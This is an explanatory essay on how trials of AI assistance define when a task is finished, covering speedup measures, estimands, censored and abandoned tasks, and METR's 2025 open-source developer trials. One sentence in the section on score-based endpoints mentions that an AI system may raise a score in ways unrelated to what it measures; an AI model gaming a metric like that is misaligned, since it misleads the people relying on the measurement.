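# When Is a Research Task Finished? Completion Endpoints in Trials of AI Assistance

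## What it means for a task in a trial to be finished

A trial of AI assistance is an experiment that compares people's work with and without an AI system. Either each participant does some tasks with the system and some without it, or one group has the system and another doesn't. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the improvement that AI causes in a person's performance, whether in time, quality or value. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls such trials "human uplift studies" and traces their method to medicine, economics and the social sciences. Trials that measure time usually report a *speedup*, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2x means the task takes half as long with AI, and a speedup below 1x means it takes longer.

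To time a task, a trial must define when the task starts and ends. The start is usually easy to define. For the end, researchers need a *completion endpoint*, a rule, written before the trial starts, for which observable event counts as finishing. Software work often has such an event, because a project's maintainers either merge a proposed change into the code or leave it out. Research rarely has one, because someone studying, for example, why a model misbehaves can nearly always run one more check, and AI may change how many checks seem worth running.

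### Random assignment and a common endpoint

If investigators in a trial could decide when to use AI, they would probably use it on the tasks where they expected it to help, and a difference in times would then mix the effect of AI with the difference between the tasks. Random assignment removes that choice by using a chance process, such as a computer's random number generator, to put each person or each task into one of two groups, called arms. AI is allowed in one arm and forbidden in the other. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, lists three major advantages of random assignment. It balances the arms on unknown as well as known factors, and it lets statisticians work out how easily chance alone could produce the observed difference. In some trials, it also makes it easier to keep participants and assessors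 from knowing who received which treatment.

Trials can randomly assign either people or tasks to work with or without AI. If they assign people, each person works in only one arm, and a few unusually fast workers can skew the results of a small trial. If they assign tasks, the same person does some with AI and some without, so differences between people largely cancel out. But the tasks must be listed before they are assigned, because someone who knows that the next task will come with AI may describe it more ambitiously. Medical trials guard against the equivalent problem with allocation concealment, which hides the next assignment from whoever is enrolling patients.

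All this makes the arms alike at the start. It does nothing to make them alike at the finish. Write T(e, no AI) for the time a task takes to reach some event *e* without AI, and T(e, AI) for the time with it. The speedup at that event is

S(e) = T(e, no AI) / T(e, AI).

Nobody observes both times for the same person on the same task, since an investigator who has solved a problem cannot solve it afresh, so a trial estimates the ratio from whole groups of tasks. Now let the arms end at different events, *a* without AI and *b* with it. The ratio becomes

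T(a, no AI) / T(b, AI) = S(a) × [T(a, AI) / T(b, AI)].

The factor in brackets measures only how far apart the two events are for a person using AI. It would distort the result even if AI had no effect on speed, and adding more tasks to the trial does not reduce it.

A mismatch like this can arise without anyone intending it. If a task counts as finished when the investigator reports being done, and people with AI make themselves do more checks before they report, then "finished" means something different for them than for people without AI.

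### Estimands and unfinished tasks

The endpoint is one part of the *estimand*, the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate, including how it treats tasks that people drop or change. The term is common in drug trials. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted from an international council, defines an estimand by the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured for each patient and a summary across the population. An estimand also covers *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment begins and alter or remove the planned measurement. The standard example is a patient switching drugs. In a trial of AI assistance, it might be an investigator abandoning a question halfway.

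In a research trial, the estimand might be the effect of access to a named model, compared with the same tools without AI, on the hours taken to reach an answer that a judge finds adequate. It would cover the questions these twelve researchers would have taken up next anyway, and be expressed as a ratio of average times. The type of average also has to be specified. Suppose one task takes 1 hour without AI and half an hour with it, and another takes 100 hours either way. The ratio of the ordinary averages is about 1.005x, because the long task accounts for nearly all of the total time. The ratio of the geometric means, which gives each task's proportional change equal weight, is about 1.4x. FDA wants these choices made before the trial, with the question settled before the method of analysis. It also warns against definitions that could make differences in the length of observation look like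 a treatment effect.

Some tasks will still be unfinished when the researchers stop observing them. These tasks are *censored*, meaning that the researchers know only that they were unfinished at that point. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction to the statistics of waiting times in cancer research, lists three causes of censoring: the study closes before the event, the patient drops out of contact, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. Similarly, in a trial of research work, the funding may end, an investigator may change jobs and stop replying, or a company may withdraw the model under study. FDA distinguishes the close of a trial, which creates missing data that the statistical analysis has to handle, from a decision to stop or switch treatment, which belongs in the definition of the estimand.

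If a task is still unfinished after 30 hours, its finishing time is censored, and 30 hours is only a lower bound on the true time. Excluding such tasks removes mostly long ones, and recording 30 hours as the finishing time makes them look shorter than they are. Both methods tend to make the arm with more unfinished tasks look faster than it was.

### Four ways to end a task

The first way a task can finish is that *someone accepts a product*. For example, a maintainer merges code, or a safety team starts using a new test. Acceptance happens as part of ordinary work, usually leaves a dated record and reflects a standard that somebody holds. But the measured time includes delays such as the accepter's holiday, and two accepters may want different things. An investigator deciding to stop is a special case in which the maker and accepter are the same person. This is the weakest form of acceptance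 for a trial of AI, because using AI may change what the person is willing to accept.

A task can also end when the work *reaches a set score*, such as when a program passes its tests or an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour nine times in ten. The required score is the same in both arms, and a computer can check it immediately. But someone has to build the scoring before the work begins, which requires knowing what a good answer would look like. A person or an AI system may also find a way to raise the score that has little to do with what it was meant to measure.

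A task can also end when *time runs out*. Everybody stops after, say, eight hours, and the researchers compare what each arm produced. Since both arms spend the same amount of time, this comparison doesn't give a speedup. Calculating one requires knowing how quality grows with hours in each arm. The result also depends heavily on the length of the limit, which readers often cannot find. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made this complaint about AI companies' published summaries of uplift studies: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

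Finally, a task can count as finished when *a judge says the work is sufficient*. The judge reads the work against a written standard, for instance that a colleague could act on the answer without redoing the analysis. This suits open-ended research best, since the standard can describe a use for the answer without specifying the answer. However, judges disagree, and they can assess only the work they are given. If an answer becomes adequate at hour 20 and the investigator submits it at hour 24, the trial records 24 unless the judge also sees earlier drafts. A *blinded judge*, who is not told whether the work involved AI, cannot favour an arm on purpose. Blinding can usually go little further, because the people doing the work know whether they have AI. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues regarded blinding the judges as a partial remedy.

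Trials often combine these rules. A judge and a time limit pair naturally, and a task is censored if it reaches the limit before the judge declares it finished.

### Why research tasks have no natural last step

An interpretability investigation tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before it answers. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, described interpretability researchers as trying to make sense of that jumble. Suppose a model refuses harmless questions about medicine doses. An investigator collects prompts that trigger the refusal and near-copies that do not, looks for internal numbers that differ between them, guesses that one pattern represents "danger", and alters that pattern to see whether the refusals stop.

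It is hard to say when an explanation of a model's behavior is finished. In *How I think about my research process explore understand*, Nanda divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and distilling the result. *My research process key mindsets truth seeking* gives the goal of the testing stage as "Find enough evidence to convince you of some key hypotheses". "Enough" has no unit, and the person who must be convinced is the one doing the work. An internal pattern representing danger may explain a model's refusals in English but not in French, and whatever produces that pattern earlier in the model needs explaining too. Complete understanding can't be the endpoint either, since Nanda, by Wiblin's account, sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. His team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and in *Our Pivot To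 Pragmatic Interpretability* he describes work grounded in proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. A trial can score a proxy task even when reverse-engineering the same model would remain unfinished.

An evaluation build produces a test for AI systems. Anthropic describes an evaluation suite as a collection of tasks that measure specific capabilities or behaviours; a suite for a customer-support agent might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations. The builder writes the tasks and a way to grade the answers, tries the suite on a few models, and fixes anything ambiguous. The builder can always add more cases, such as another kind of refund, and the models under test keep changing. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a page of training material, recommends treating evaluations as "a live suite", because old cases stop separating better models from worse ones as models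 improve, and somebody has to write new ones.

An experiment changes one thing, holds the rest as steady as possible and measures what follows. For example, a researcher might train two copies of a model, leaving one kind of document out of the second copy's training data, and compare their behaviour. More runs reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, and any result could still come from a cause that nobody has checked. Physicists have long faced this problem, which is the subject of the historian Peter Galison's *How Experiments End* (1987). Hendry (1989), reviewing the book, observed that the process has no absolute ending and that a group stops when it has settled a result to a certain level of satisfaction, which differs between individuals.

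Another reviewer, Franklin (1988), discussed Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas, who measured a number relating an electron's magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for systematic errors when they got 1, the value that fitted their belief about where magnetism comes from. The accepted value is close to 2. Members of the same team can also disagree about when an experiment is finished. Franklin recounts that, in the group that discovered a new kind of particle interaction with the Gargamelle detector, some members gave great weight to a single photograph, while others found the spatial pattern of many events decisive. Pickering (1988) summarised Galison's view as that experimentation ends in persuasive argument. If so, this is awkward for trials of AI, because a tool that drafts persuasive arguments quickly could end an experiment sooner without adding any evidence.

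AI assistance could also delay the end of a task. When a further check takes ten minutes instead of a day, a sensible investigator runs more checks, so a useful tool may increase the total time.

### One investigation, three speedups

Suppose we could watch a hypothetical investigator's work on the refusal problem twice, with the same investigation done once without AI and once with it. The hours are *active human time*, which includes the time the person spends working and excludes time when only the AI or the computer is running.

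| Event | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First finding | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2.5x |
| Adequate answer | 20 hours | 18 hours | 1.1x |
| Investigator stops | 24 hours | 30 hours | 0.8x |

AI makes the investigator two and a half times as fast if the endpoint is the first finding, but slower if the endpoint is the decision to stop. The person, the question and the AI system are the same in both cases.

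Splitting the work into stretches shows where the reversal comes from. Getting from the first finding to an adequate answer takes 10 hours without AI and 14 with it, so AI gives back four of the six hours it saved at the start. Perhaps the early finding was a plausible guess that needed a lot of checking. After the adequate answer, the investigator carries on for 4 hours without AI and for 12 with it. Those 12 hours might be pointless polishing, or they might have produced a second result worth more than the first, and the times alone cannot settle which. (A change in what the task delivers, or *scope change*, needs separate treatment.)

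Mixing endpoints distorts the measured speedup far more. Comparing the stop without AI to the first finding with AI gives 24/4, or 6x. Comparing the first finding without AI to the stop with AI gives 10/30, or 0.33x. With a fixed time limit, the result depends on where the limit falls. At 5 hours, only the AI version has a finding. At 12 hours, both have a finding but neither has an adequate answer. At 19 hours, only the AI version has an adequate answer, and at 21 hours both do.

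Each speedup in the table is useful to someone. A research lead deciding whether a direction is promising wants the first finding sooner, a team waiting to fix the model needs the adequate answer, and whoever pays the investigator's salary has reason to look at the total. The researchers running a trial must choose among these measures before seeing the times, because the same records can support a claim of either acceleration or slowdown. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for a primary outcome that is fixed in advance and defined completely enough for other researchers to use it.

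### Ending a task and ending the trial

A trial also needs a rule for when the whole study ends, which is easy to confuse with the completion endpoint. The completion endpoint determines when each task is finished, while this rule ends the trial itself, for example after 200 tasks, on 30 June, or earlier if the results so far justify it. Stopping early because of the results requires interim analyses, which examine the data while the trial is still running. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises planning these analyses in the protocol, ideally with an independent committee carrying them out, because repeated testing without a statistical correction raises the chance of a false positive well above the nominal 5%.

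When the task is itself an experiment, a third rule, the *stopping criterion*, determines when that experiment's data collection ends. An investigator may complete all the planned training runs and still need two days of analysis and writing to reach the task's endpoint, while the trial continues for months.

The rule for ending a trial can hide differences in when tasks finish. Suppose the trial ends when the hypothetical investigator has worked 22 hours, and the endpoint is the investigator's decision to stop. Both versions of the task are then censored at 22 hours and look identical, although one would have ended at 24 hours and the other at 30. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by closing the trial to new tasks well before they stop observing the open ones. The gap has to be long enough for tasks in the slower arm to finish, and nobody knows before the trial which arm that will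 be.

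## Merged pull requests in METR's early-2025 trial

In the first half of 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which a task ended when a project merged the developer's change. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, a speedup of about 0.84x. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Because they were wrong about the direction of the effect, their sense of whether the result was right could not have exposed a badly chosen endpoint.

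### From an issue to a merge

An open-source project keeps its code in a *repository* that anyone can read. Work often starts from an *issue*, an entry in the project's tracker that describes a bug, a missing feature or some other task. A developer writes the code and submits a *pull request*, a proposal to change the repository. Another developer, often one of the *maintainers* who look after the project, reviews the change by reading and testing it, and may ask for corrections. After the author makes any corrections, someone *merges* the change, making it part of the project's code, and the issue closes.

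One pull request to pandas, a Python data library, fixed a function that sometimes returned correlations above 1, the mathematical maximum. The reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Reviewers can therefore add work as well as approve it. Review practices also differ between projects, from in-depth review to contributors merging changes with no review.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

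METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the Haskell compiler GHC. Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to work on. METR asked for tasks of at most two hours, or longer tasks broken into parts of about that length. The average task took 2.0 hours, so many took longer than that.

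For every issue, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. They assigned 25 early issues by a slightly different method, and leaving those out changes the result very little. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. In the other arm, they could not use generative AI.

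METR paid developers $150 an hour. It considered paying a bonus for each finished issue to encourage speed, but worried that developers would split their issues into smaller ones or lower their standards. Hourly pay avoids both problems but gives developers no financial reason to hurry in either arm.

### Which minutes count

METR's instructions to the developers include a worked example. A developer spends two and a half hours, spread over a week, understanding an issue, writing and testing the code, and opening a pull request they are satisfied with. Three days later, a reviewer asks for changes, which the developer makes in 20 minutes. The pull request is then ready to merge.

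The trial records 2 hours 50 minutes for this task, which excludes the three days of waiting and the reviewer's reading time. If the reviewer approves the change as it stands, or if nobody reviews it, the time after review is zero. The task ends at the merge, but the trial counts only the author's active time up to that point. The instructions give no rule for time spent waiting while an AI generates code. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, such waiting took up about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks.

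Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 minutes without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tasks took around two hours, so roughly nine-tenths of the measured time came before any reviewer saw the code. The trial therefore mostly measured how long developers took to produce work that satisfied them. That would be a weak endpoint if they could set their own standard, but they knew their projects would check the work, and all of them told METR that they typically submit only high-quality pull requests. Review seems to have affected the times mainly through what developers did to prepare for it.

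### From minutes to a 19% slowdown

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as the percentage change in completion time:

Δ = E[T | AI allowed] / E[T | AI forbidden] − 1

Here T is the completion time and E is the average over tasks of this kind. A Δ of −50% means tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means they take twice as long. The speedup is 1/(1 + Δ).

The plain averages from the trial give a Δ of 34%. But the coin had put slightly harder issues in the AI arm. Before assignment, the developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the issues in the other arm. A gap of that size often arises by chance, and the researchers corrected for it with a regression:

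log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if not, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The term δ·log F accounts for the part of the time that the forecast predicts, so β measures the difference AI makes between tasks with the same forecast. The estimated effect, exp(β) − 1, is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to about 40%. The correction is fair because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which issues would allow AI.

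Most of the gap between 34% and 19% comes from difficulty. The AI arm's issues were 116/106, or 1.09, times as hard by forecast, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives a rough adjusted ratio of 1.22. The rest of the gap probably comes from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks compared with an ordinary average. The method also assumes that times scatter around the forecasts in the same way in both arms. If AI usually saves a little time but occasionally causes a long delay, exp(β) will understate its effect on average time.

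These figures apply to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a repeat trial that August, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new trial's data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

### Work that never reached a merge

By the end of the study, 27 issues had a finished pull request that nobody had reviewed. The researchers filled in the unknown time after review with the average for the same arm. They then tested two extreme assumptions, first adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one arm and nothing to those in the other, then the reverse. The estimated slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other. Missing reviews can't overturn the result because review accounted for so little of the time.

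Abandoned tasks are harder to handle. Developers had committed to completing every issue on their lists, so that they couldn't pick the easy ones after seeing the assignment. Some ran out of time anyway, leaving 7 issues undone in the arm without AI and 6 in the arm with it. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished every issue in both arms and 42% among those who finished all their no-AI issues. The difference mostly shows how much an estimate can vary when it is based on only some of 16 developers.

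Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues. Eleven had turned out too hard, five no longer mattered, and someone else had already done three. These are intercurrent events, and the eleven hard issues are the most troublesome because they would probably have had some of the longest completion times. Having AI may also affect whether a developer finds an issue too hard. METR asked the developers about this, reviewed the dropped issues by hand, and found no sign that the assignment had driven the decisions. But Becker and colleagues do not say how the 24 divided between the arms. In all, 37 issues had no completion time and 246 had one, so the losses could affect the result if they fell mostly in one arm.

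### Did AI make the tasks bigger?

Listing the issues before randomization doesn't stop an issue from growing once work has begun. METR told developers they could keep their descriptions short because the researcher collecting the lists did not need to understand them. A developer allowed to use AI might then write extra tests or tidy up nearby code, and so take longer without being less productive.

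After the trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers whether their AI-allowed issues had tended to grow in scope. Those who said yes had a smaller slowdown than those who said no, the opposite of what you would expect if growth explained the slowdown. In interviews, one developer said that he knew how his changes should be made and that the scope did not vary. Another described making tedious changes because AI was there to help. None of this deserves much weight, because the same people had misjudged whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

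On issues where AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the issue would take without AI. For example, if a developer wrote 100 lines for an issue forecast at two hours when AI was not allowed, they would be expected to write about 147 for one with the same forecast when it was. Because this measure accounts for the planned size of the job, it bears on scope more directly than a plain line count would.

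The 47% difference in lines of code is still weak evidence that the tasks grew. If AI had no effect on the amount of code, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six. Extra lines can also come from wordier code that does the same job, or from automatically generated files. The tasks may therefore have grown a good deal or not at all. To find out, a blinded judge would have to compare each merged change with the original issue and mark anything not requested there.

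If AI-allowed issues had 47% more code per forecast hour and took 19% longer, the developers wrote very roughly 24% more code per hour worked. METR might therefore have reported a gain from the same work if it had chosen lines of code per hour as its outcome.

### Counting output instead of timing tasks

Becker and colleagues list three other studies of real software work that used outcomes of that kind. Gambacorta and colleagues found 55% more lines of code with AI, Yeverechyahu and colleagues found 37% more commits (saved sets of changes), and Cui and colleagues found 26% more pull requests.

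METR objects that AI can raise all these counts without anyone getting more done. A model may write thirty lines where a person would write ten, and a developer may submit three small pull requests when one would have been enough. Counts of resolved issues have a similar problem, since one issue might be a spelling mistake and another a week's work.

Counts do have the advantage of including jobs that people take on only because AI has made them easier, which a trial with a fixed list of tasks misses. But they don't show whether the extra jobs were worth doing or led to anything. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity without a matching rise in software output. Code review was the bottleneck with AI agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes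 needed revision.

That finding is a problem for METR's measure too. If a developer saves an hour by using AI but the reviewer spends an extra hour checking the result, METR's measure still shows an hour saved. A trial could avoid this by adding the reviewer's active time to the developer's.

### Passing tests and getting merged

Automated tests are an easier endpoint to measure than review, and METR has checked how closely passing them matches what a maintainer would accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the trial without human help. The agent's code passed the original human developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, in 38% of attempts.

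The researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests closely and found none ready to merge. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had gaps in documentation or formatting faults. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had averaged to do these issues from scratch. A trial that stopped timing when the tests passed would leave out this remaining work. The estimates are rough and came from METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers.

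METR later had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI had only one attempt at each, whereas a human author can respond to comments and try again, so this doesn't show what AI could do with feedback.

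The adjustment matters as much as the main result. METR had mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that these projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so review is a noisier standard than it looks. In a trial like METR's, this noise mostly adds revision time, because an author can fix and resubmit a rejected change. Tests can also wrongly reject a change. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests that come with a pull request check one particular solution and can fail another that works equally well.

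### Does the standard stay put?

A merge also depends on what reviewers ask for at the time. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents arrived there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active, so the change seems to be general. Chen and Stratton found reviews getting longer inside firms, however, so the trend may not hold everywhere. Changing review standards do little harm within a single trial, because both arms face the same reviewers in the same months. They make trials from different years harder to compare, because tasks could reach a merge sooner in a later trial just because reviewers asked for less.

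Work on a pull request can continue after it is merged. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced 6,774 merged pull requests by AI coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same repositories. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. Those agents worked largely by themselves, whereas the developers in METR's trial read and edited what the AI produced. Agents also wrote most of the fixes, so the fixes may have taken little human time. Still, a trial that uses merging as its endpoint could follow each change for a month or two afterwards and add any repair time to the total.

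### A slow test and five pull requests

One of the trial's 16 developers was Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, used mainly for automated testing. One of his tasks was to find out why a single test sometimes took more than 70 seconds on the machines that check the project's code. He was randomly assigned to be allowed AI for it. The task was more investigation than construction, since nobody knew at the outset what the cause was or whether there was only one. It led to five pull requests.

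Denicola's performance task in the AI arm took 4 hours 7 minutes, against a forecast of 30 minutes. This is almost certainly the same job, because no other AI-allowed task on his list was about speed, and the one similar task, an option to turn off the processing of page styles, was in the arm without AI.

Nobody knows how long the slow-test job would have taken without AI, so its overrun of eight times the forecast doesn't show that AI slowed it down. Tasks in both arms overran their forecasts. A batch of test-writing with AI took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour, and an infrastructure job without AI took 90 minutes instead of 60. One such task also can't explain the trial's result. If the slow-test job had taken exactly 30 minutes, the overall slowdown would have been about 17% instead of 19%.

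Denicola's list also shows the problem METR avoided by not counting pull requests. Excluding one job that he split between the arms, his eight jobs with AI produced 15 pull requests and his nine without it produced 12, which is about 40% more per job with AI. The number of issues attached to those jobs differs even more, with 48 for the AI jobs and 9 for the others, because three of the AI-allowed jobs each combined a batch of small issues, including one that covered 24 old bugs. METR had developers list their jobs before the coin flip, so most of this difference probably reflects which jobs happened to land in which arm.

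But if the whole job is timed, the merges don't show when it was finished. Merging the first pull request, or even the fifth, would not show that the test was now fast. The job was finished when Denicola decided that he had dealt with enough of the problem. He was also jsdom's only active maintainer, so nobody else was as well placed to dispute that decision. A better endpoint might have been, for example, twenty runs in a row with no test taking more than ten seconds. Denicola could have written that down before he started, and anyone could have checked it afterwards.

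### What a merge supplies

Three features make a merge useful as an endpoint, and other events that might end a task have fewer of them.

| Event | Standard that existed before the task | Outside gatekeeper | Dated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull request | Yes, in the project's rules and habits | Usually, though some authors merge their own work | Yes |
| Closed issue | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
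| Research milestone, such as a first convincing finding | Only if someone writes one | Only if someone appoints one | Only if someone records it |

A closed issue may record only the date it was closed. A developer can close an issue because the bug is fixed, because it duplicates another issue, or because nobody cares about it any more, and a count of closed issues includes all three. When merging a pull request closes the issue, the merge is the standard for completion.

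Of the three, the date is the easiest to add to a research milestone, since an investigator can log when a result first appears. A gatekeeper is harder to add, because a colleague has to set aside time to read the work and be willing to send it back. The standard is the hardest, because a colleague asked whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is convincing enough may have no earlier case to compare it with. A maintainer judging a pull request, by contrast, can draw on written rules and thousands of earlier merges in the same project, all of which predate the trial.

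## Abandoned and overlapping tasks in METR's late-2025 trial

METR began repeating its trial with the same design in August 2025, as developers were starting to hand whole tasks to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the early-2025 trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider mix of projects, including small and young ones. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

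Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect. The early trial found a 19% slowdown, but only 10 of its 16 developers returned, and they may differ from those who didn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarised the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration", but METR's longer account treats the data as only very weak evidence for how much the effect of AI had grown.

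### Tasks that never entered the trial

METR distrusts its estimates mainly because of choices developers made before random assignment. More developers declined to take part, since the trial would have made them do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, though METR doesn't say what share of tasks was held back. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

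A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but the trial would measure no saving if the developer withheld the 20-hour task.

That finding would be correct for the nine submitted tasks. Random assignment still makes the two arms comparable, but the comparison covers only the work that people were willing to risk doing without AI, so the estimand's population has changed. A better completion endpoint can't fix this, because the trial has no completion times for tasks that were never submitted.

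METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. The argument depends only on developers knowing roughly which of their tasks AI would speed up most. In the early trial, developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all, but people can misjudge the average effect and still rank their tasks correctly.

### Tasks that entered and were never finished

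After assignment, some developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. METR considered this less serious than the selection before assignment, but unlike that selection, it makes the tasks with recorded times differ between the two arms.

In a hypothetical trial, AI halves the time every task takes. Each arm has ten tasks, five that take 2 hours without AI and five that take 10. Developers in the AI arm finish all ten, which take 1 hour or 5 hours each, an average of 3. Developers in the no-AI arm abandon four of the long tasks, and the six they finish take 20 hours in total, an average of 3.3.

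Comparing only completed tasks therefore suggests that AI reduces task time by 10%. The true reduction is 50%, because the ten no-AI tasks would have averaged 6 hours if developers had finished them all. A larger trial with the same pattern of quitting would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be about 10%.

Adjusting for forecasts, as METR did in the early trial, can help. If the developers had correctly forecast 2 hours and 10 hours, the adjustment would compare long tasks with long tasks and recover the 50%. If they had forecast 6 hours for everything, it would change nothing. Real forecasts fall between these extremes. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the forecast and actual times of no-AI tasks in the early trial, so forecasts accounted for only about a third of the variation. People often quit because a task turns out harder than they expected,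 and a forecast made beforehand doesn't capture that unexpected difficulty.

Unfinished work can also make AI look better than it is. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which developers attempted robotics tasks with an AI agent and without AI. They completed 3 of 12 tasks with the agent and 9 of 12 without AI on the first day, and 1 of 9 with the agent and 5 of 9 without on the second. The one task completed with the agent on the second day took less time than it had without AI on the first. Someone who compared only those two times would conclude that the agent helped, even though developers failed to complete the other eight tasks they attempted with it that day.

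Even finished tasks may not have ended at the same point. Some developers told METR that the quality of their final work differed between the arms, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. METR doesn't say which arm did more. If it was the AI arm, the recorded times understate the speedup, and if it was the no-AI arm, they overstate it. (Some developers also chose different kinds of task because they had agents, which is a problem of scope and value more than of unfinished work.)

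### Five ways to count an abandoned task

Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or die. The FDA-adopted guideline ICH E9(R1) describes five strategies for handling such intercurrent events, each corresponding to a different question. Suppose the investigator in the refusal example, working without AI towards an adequate answer, has a first finding at hour 10 and permanently abandons the project at hour 12.

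Under a *treatment policy* strategy, researchers ignore the event and use whatever outcome follows. This works well when people break the rules but still finish. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an estimated 13% of the group without AI assistance seem to have used AI anyway, and the main analysis kept them in their assigned group. This makes the estimated effect of AI smaller than it would be against a group with no AI at all. The strategy would also work for the refusal project if a colleague took it over, since the hours could be counted until there was an answer. If nobody takes it over, there is no finishing time to use. FDA and *The estimands framework*, an introduction to the guideline, both rule out the strategy for terminal events such as death, and dropping a project for good is the same kind of event.

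A *hypothetical* strategy estimates how long the project would have taken if the investigator had carried on. Most people mean this when they talk about a speedup, and it gives the 50% in the invented example. FDA wants the imagined scenario spelled out, because an investigator who carried on for higher trial pay would take a different amount of time from one who carried on because the problem turned out to be easier. If no one could answer the research question, there is no such time to estimate.

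A *composite* strategy makes abandonment part of the outcome. The researchers might ask whether each task reached an adequate answer within 40 hours and count abandoned tasks as failures. For the invented tasks, with a limit of 10 hours, 6 out of 10 succeed without AI and 10 out of 10 with it. Every task stays in the analysis, and nobody has to guess a missing time. But the result isn't a speedup, and it treats all quitting as failure, when giving up on a bad question after 12 hours may be good research. The FDA allows abandonment to be handled differently depending on the reason for it. A protocol could count a dead end as finished if a blinded judge agrees, and count a task as unfinished if someone dropped it because working without AI was tedious.

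A *while-on-treatment* strategy uses only what happened before the event. The first finding at hour 10 would count, and the missing answer would not count against the investigator. The strategy needs an intermediate result, since a project with only a final endpoint has nothing to measure by hour 12. FDA advises particular care when the event is more common in one arm. If people without AI quit hard projects early, their data will come mostly from the opening hours, which may be the easy part.

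Finally, a *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to tasks that people would finish with or without AI. In the invented example, these are the five short tasks and one of the long ones, and AI halves their times too. However, nobody can tell which of the AI arm's long tasks would have been finished without AI. The 10% result came from comparing the tasks that people actually finished, which is a different comparison, and FDA warns against confusing the two.

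Researchers can still put limits on the answer. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, which reports an experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Everyone had the same AI tool, but half the pairs had to follow a set procedure for using it together, and those pairs produced far fewer documents. The researchers calculated *Lee bounds* by dropping results from the arm with more finished work until both arms had the same completion rate, first dropping the highest results and then, separately, the lowest. This method assumes that the treatment can change completion in only one direction. In METR's trial, that would mean assuming AI never causes anyone to abandon a task.

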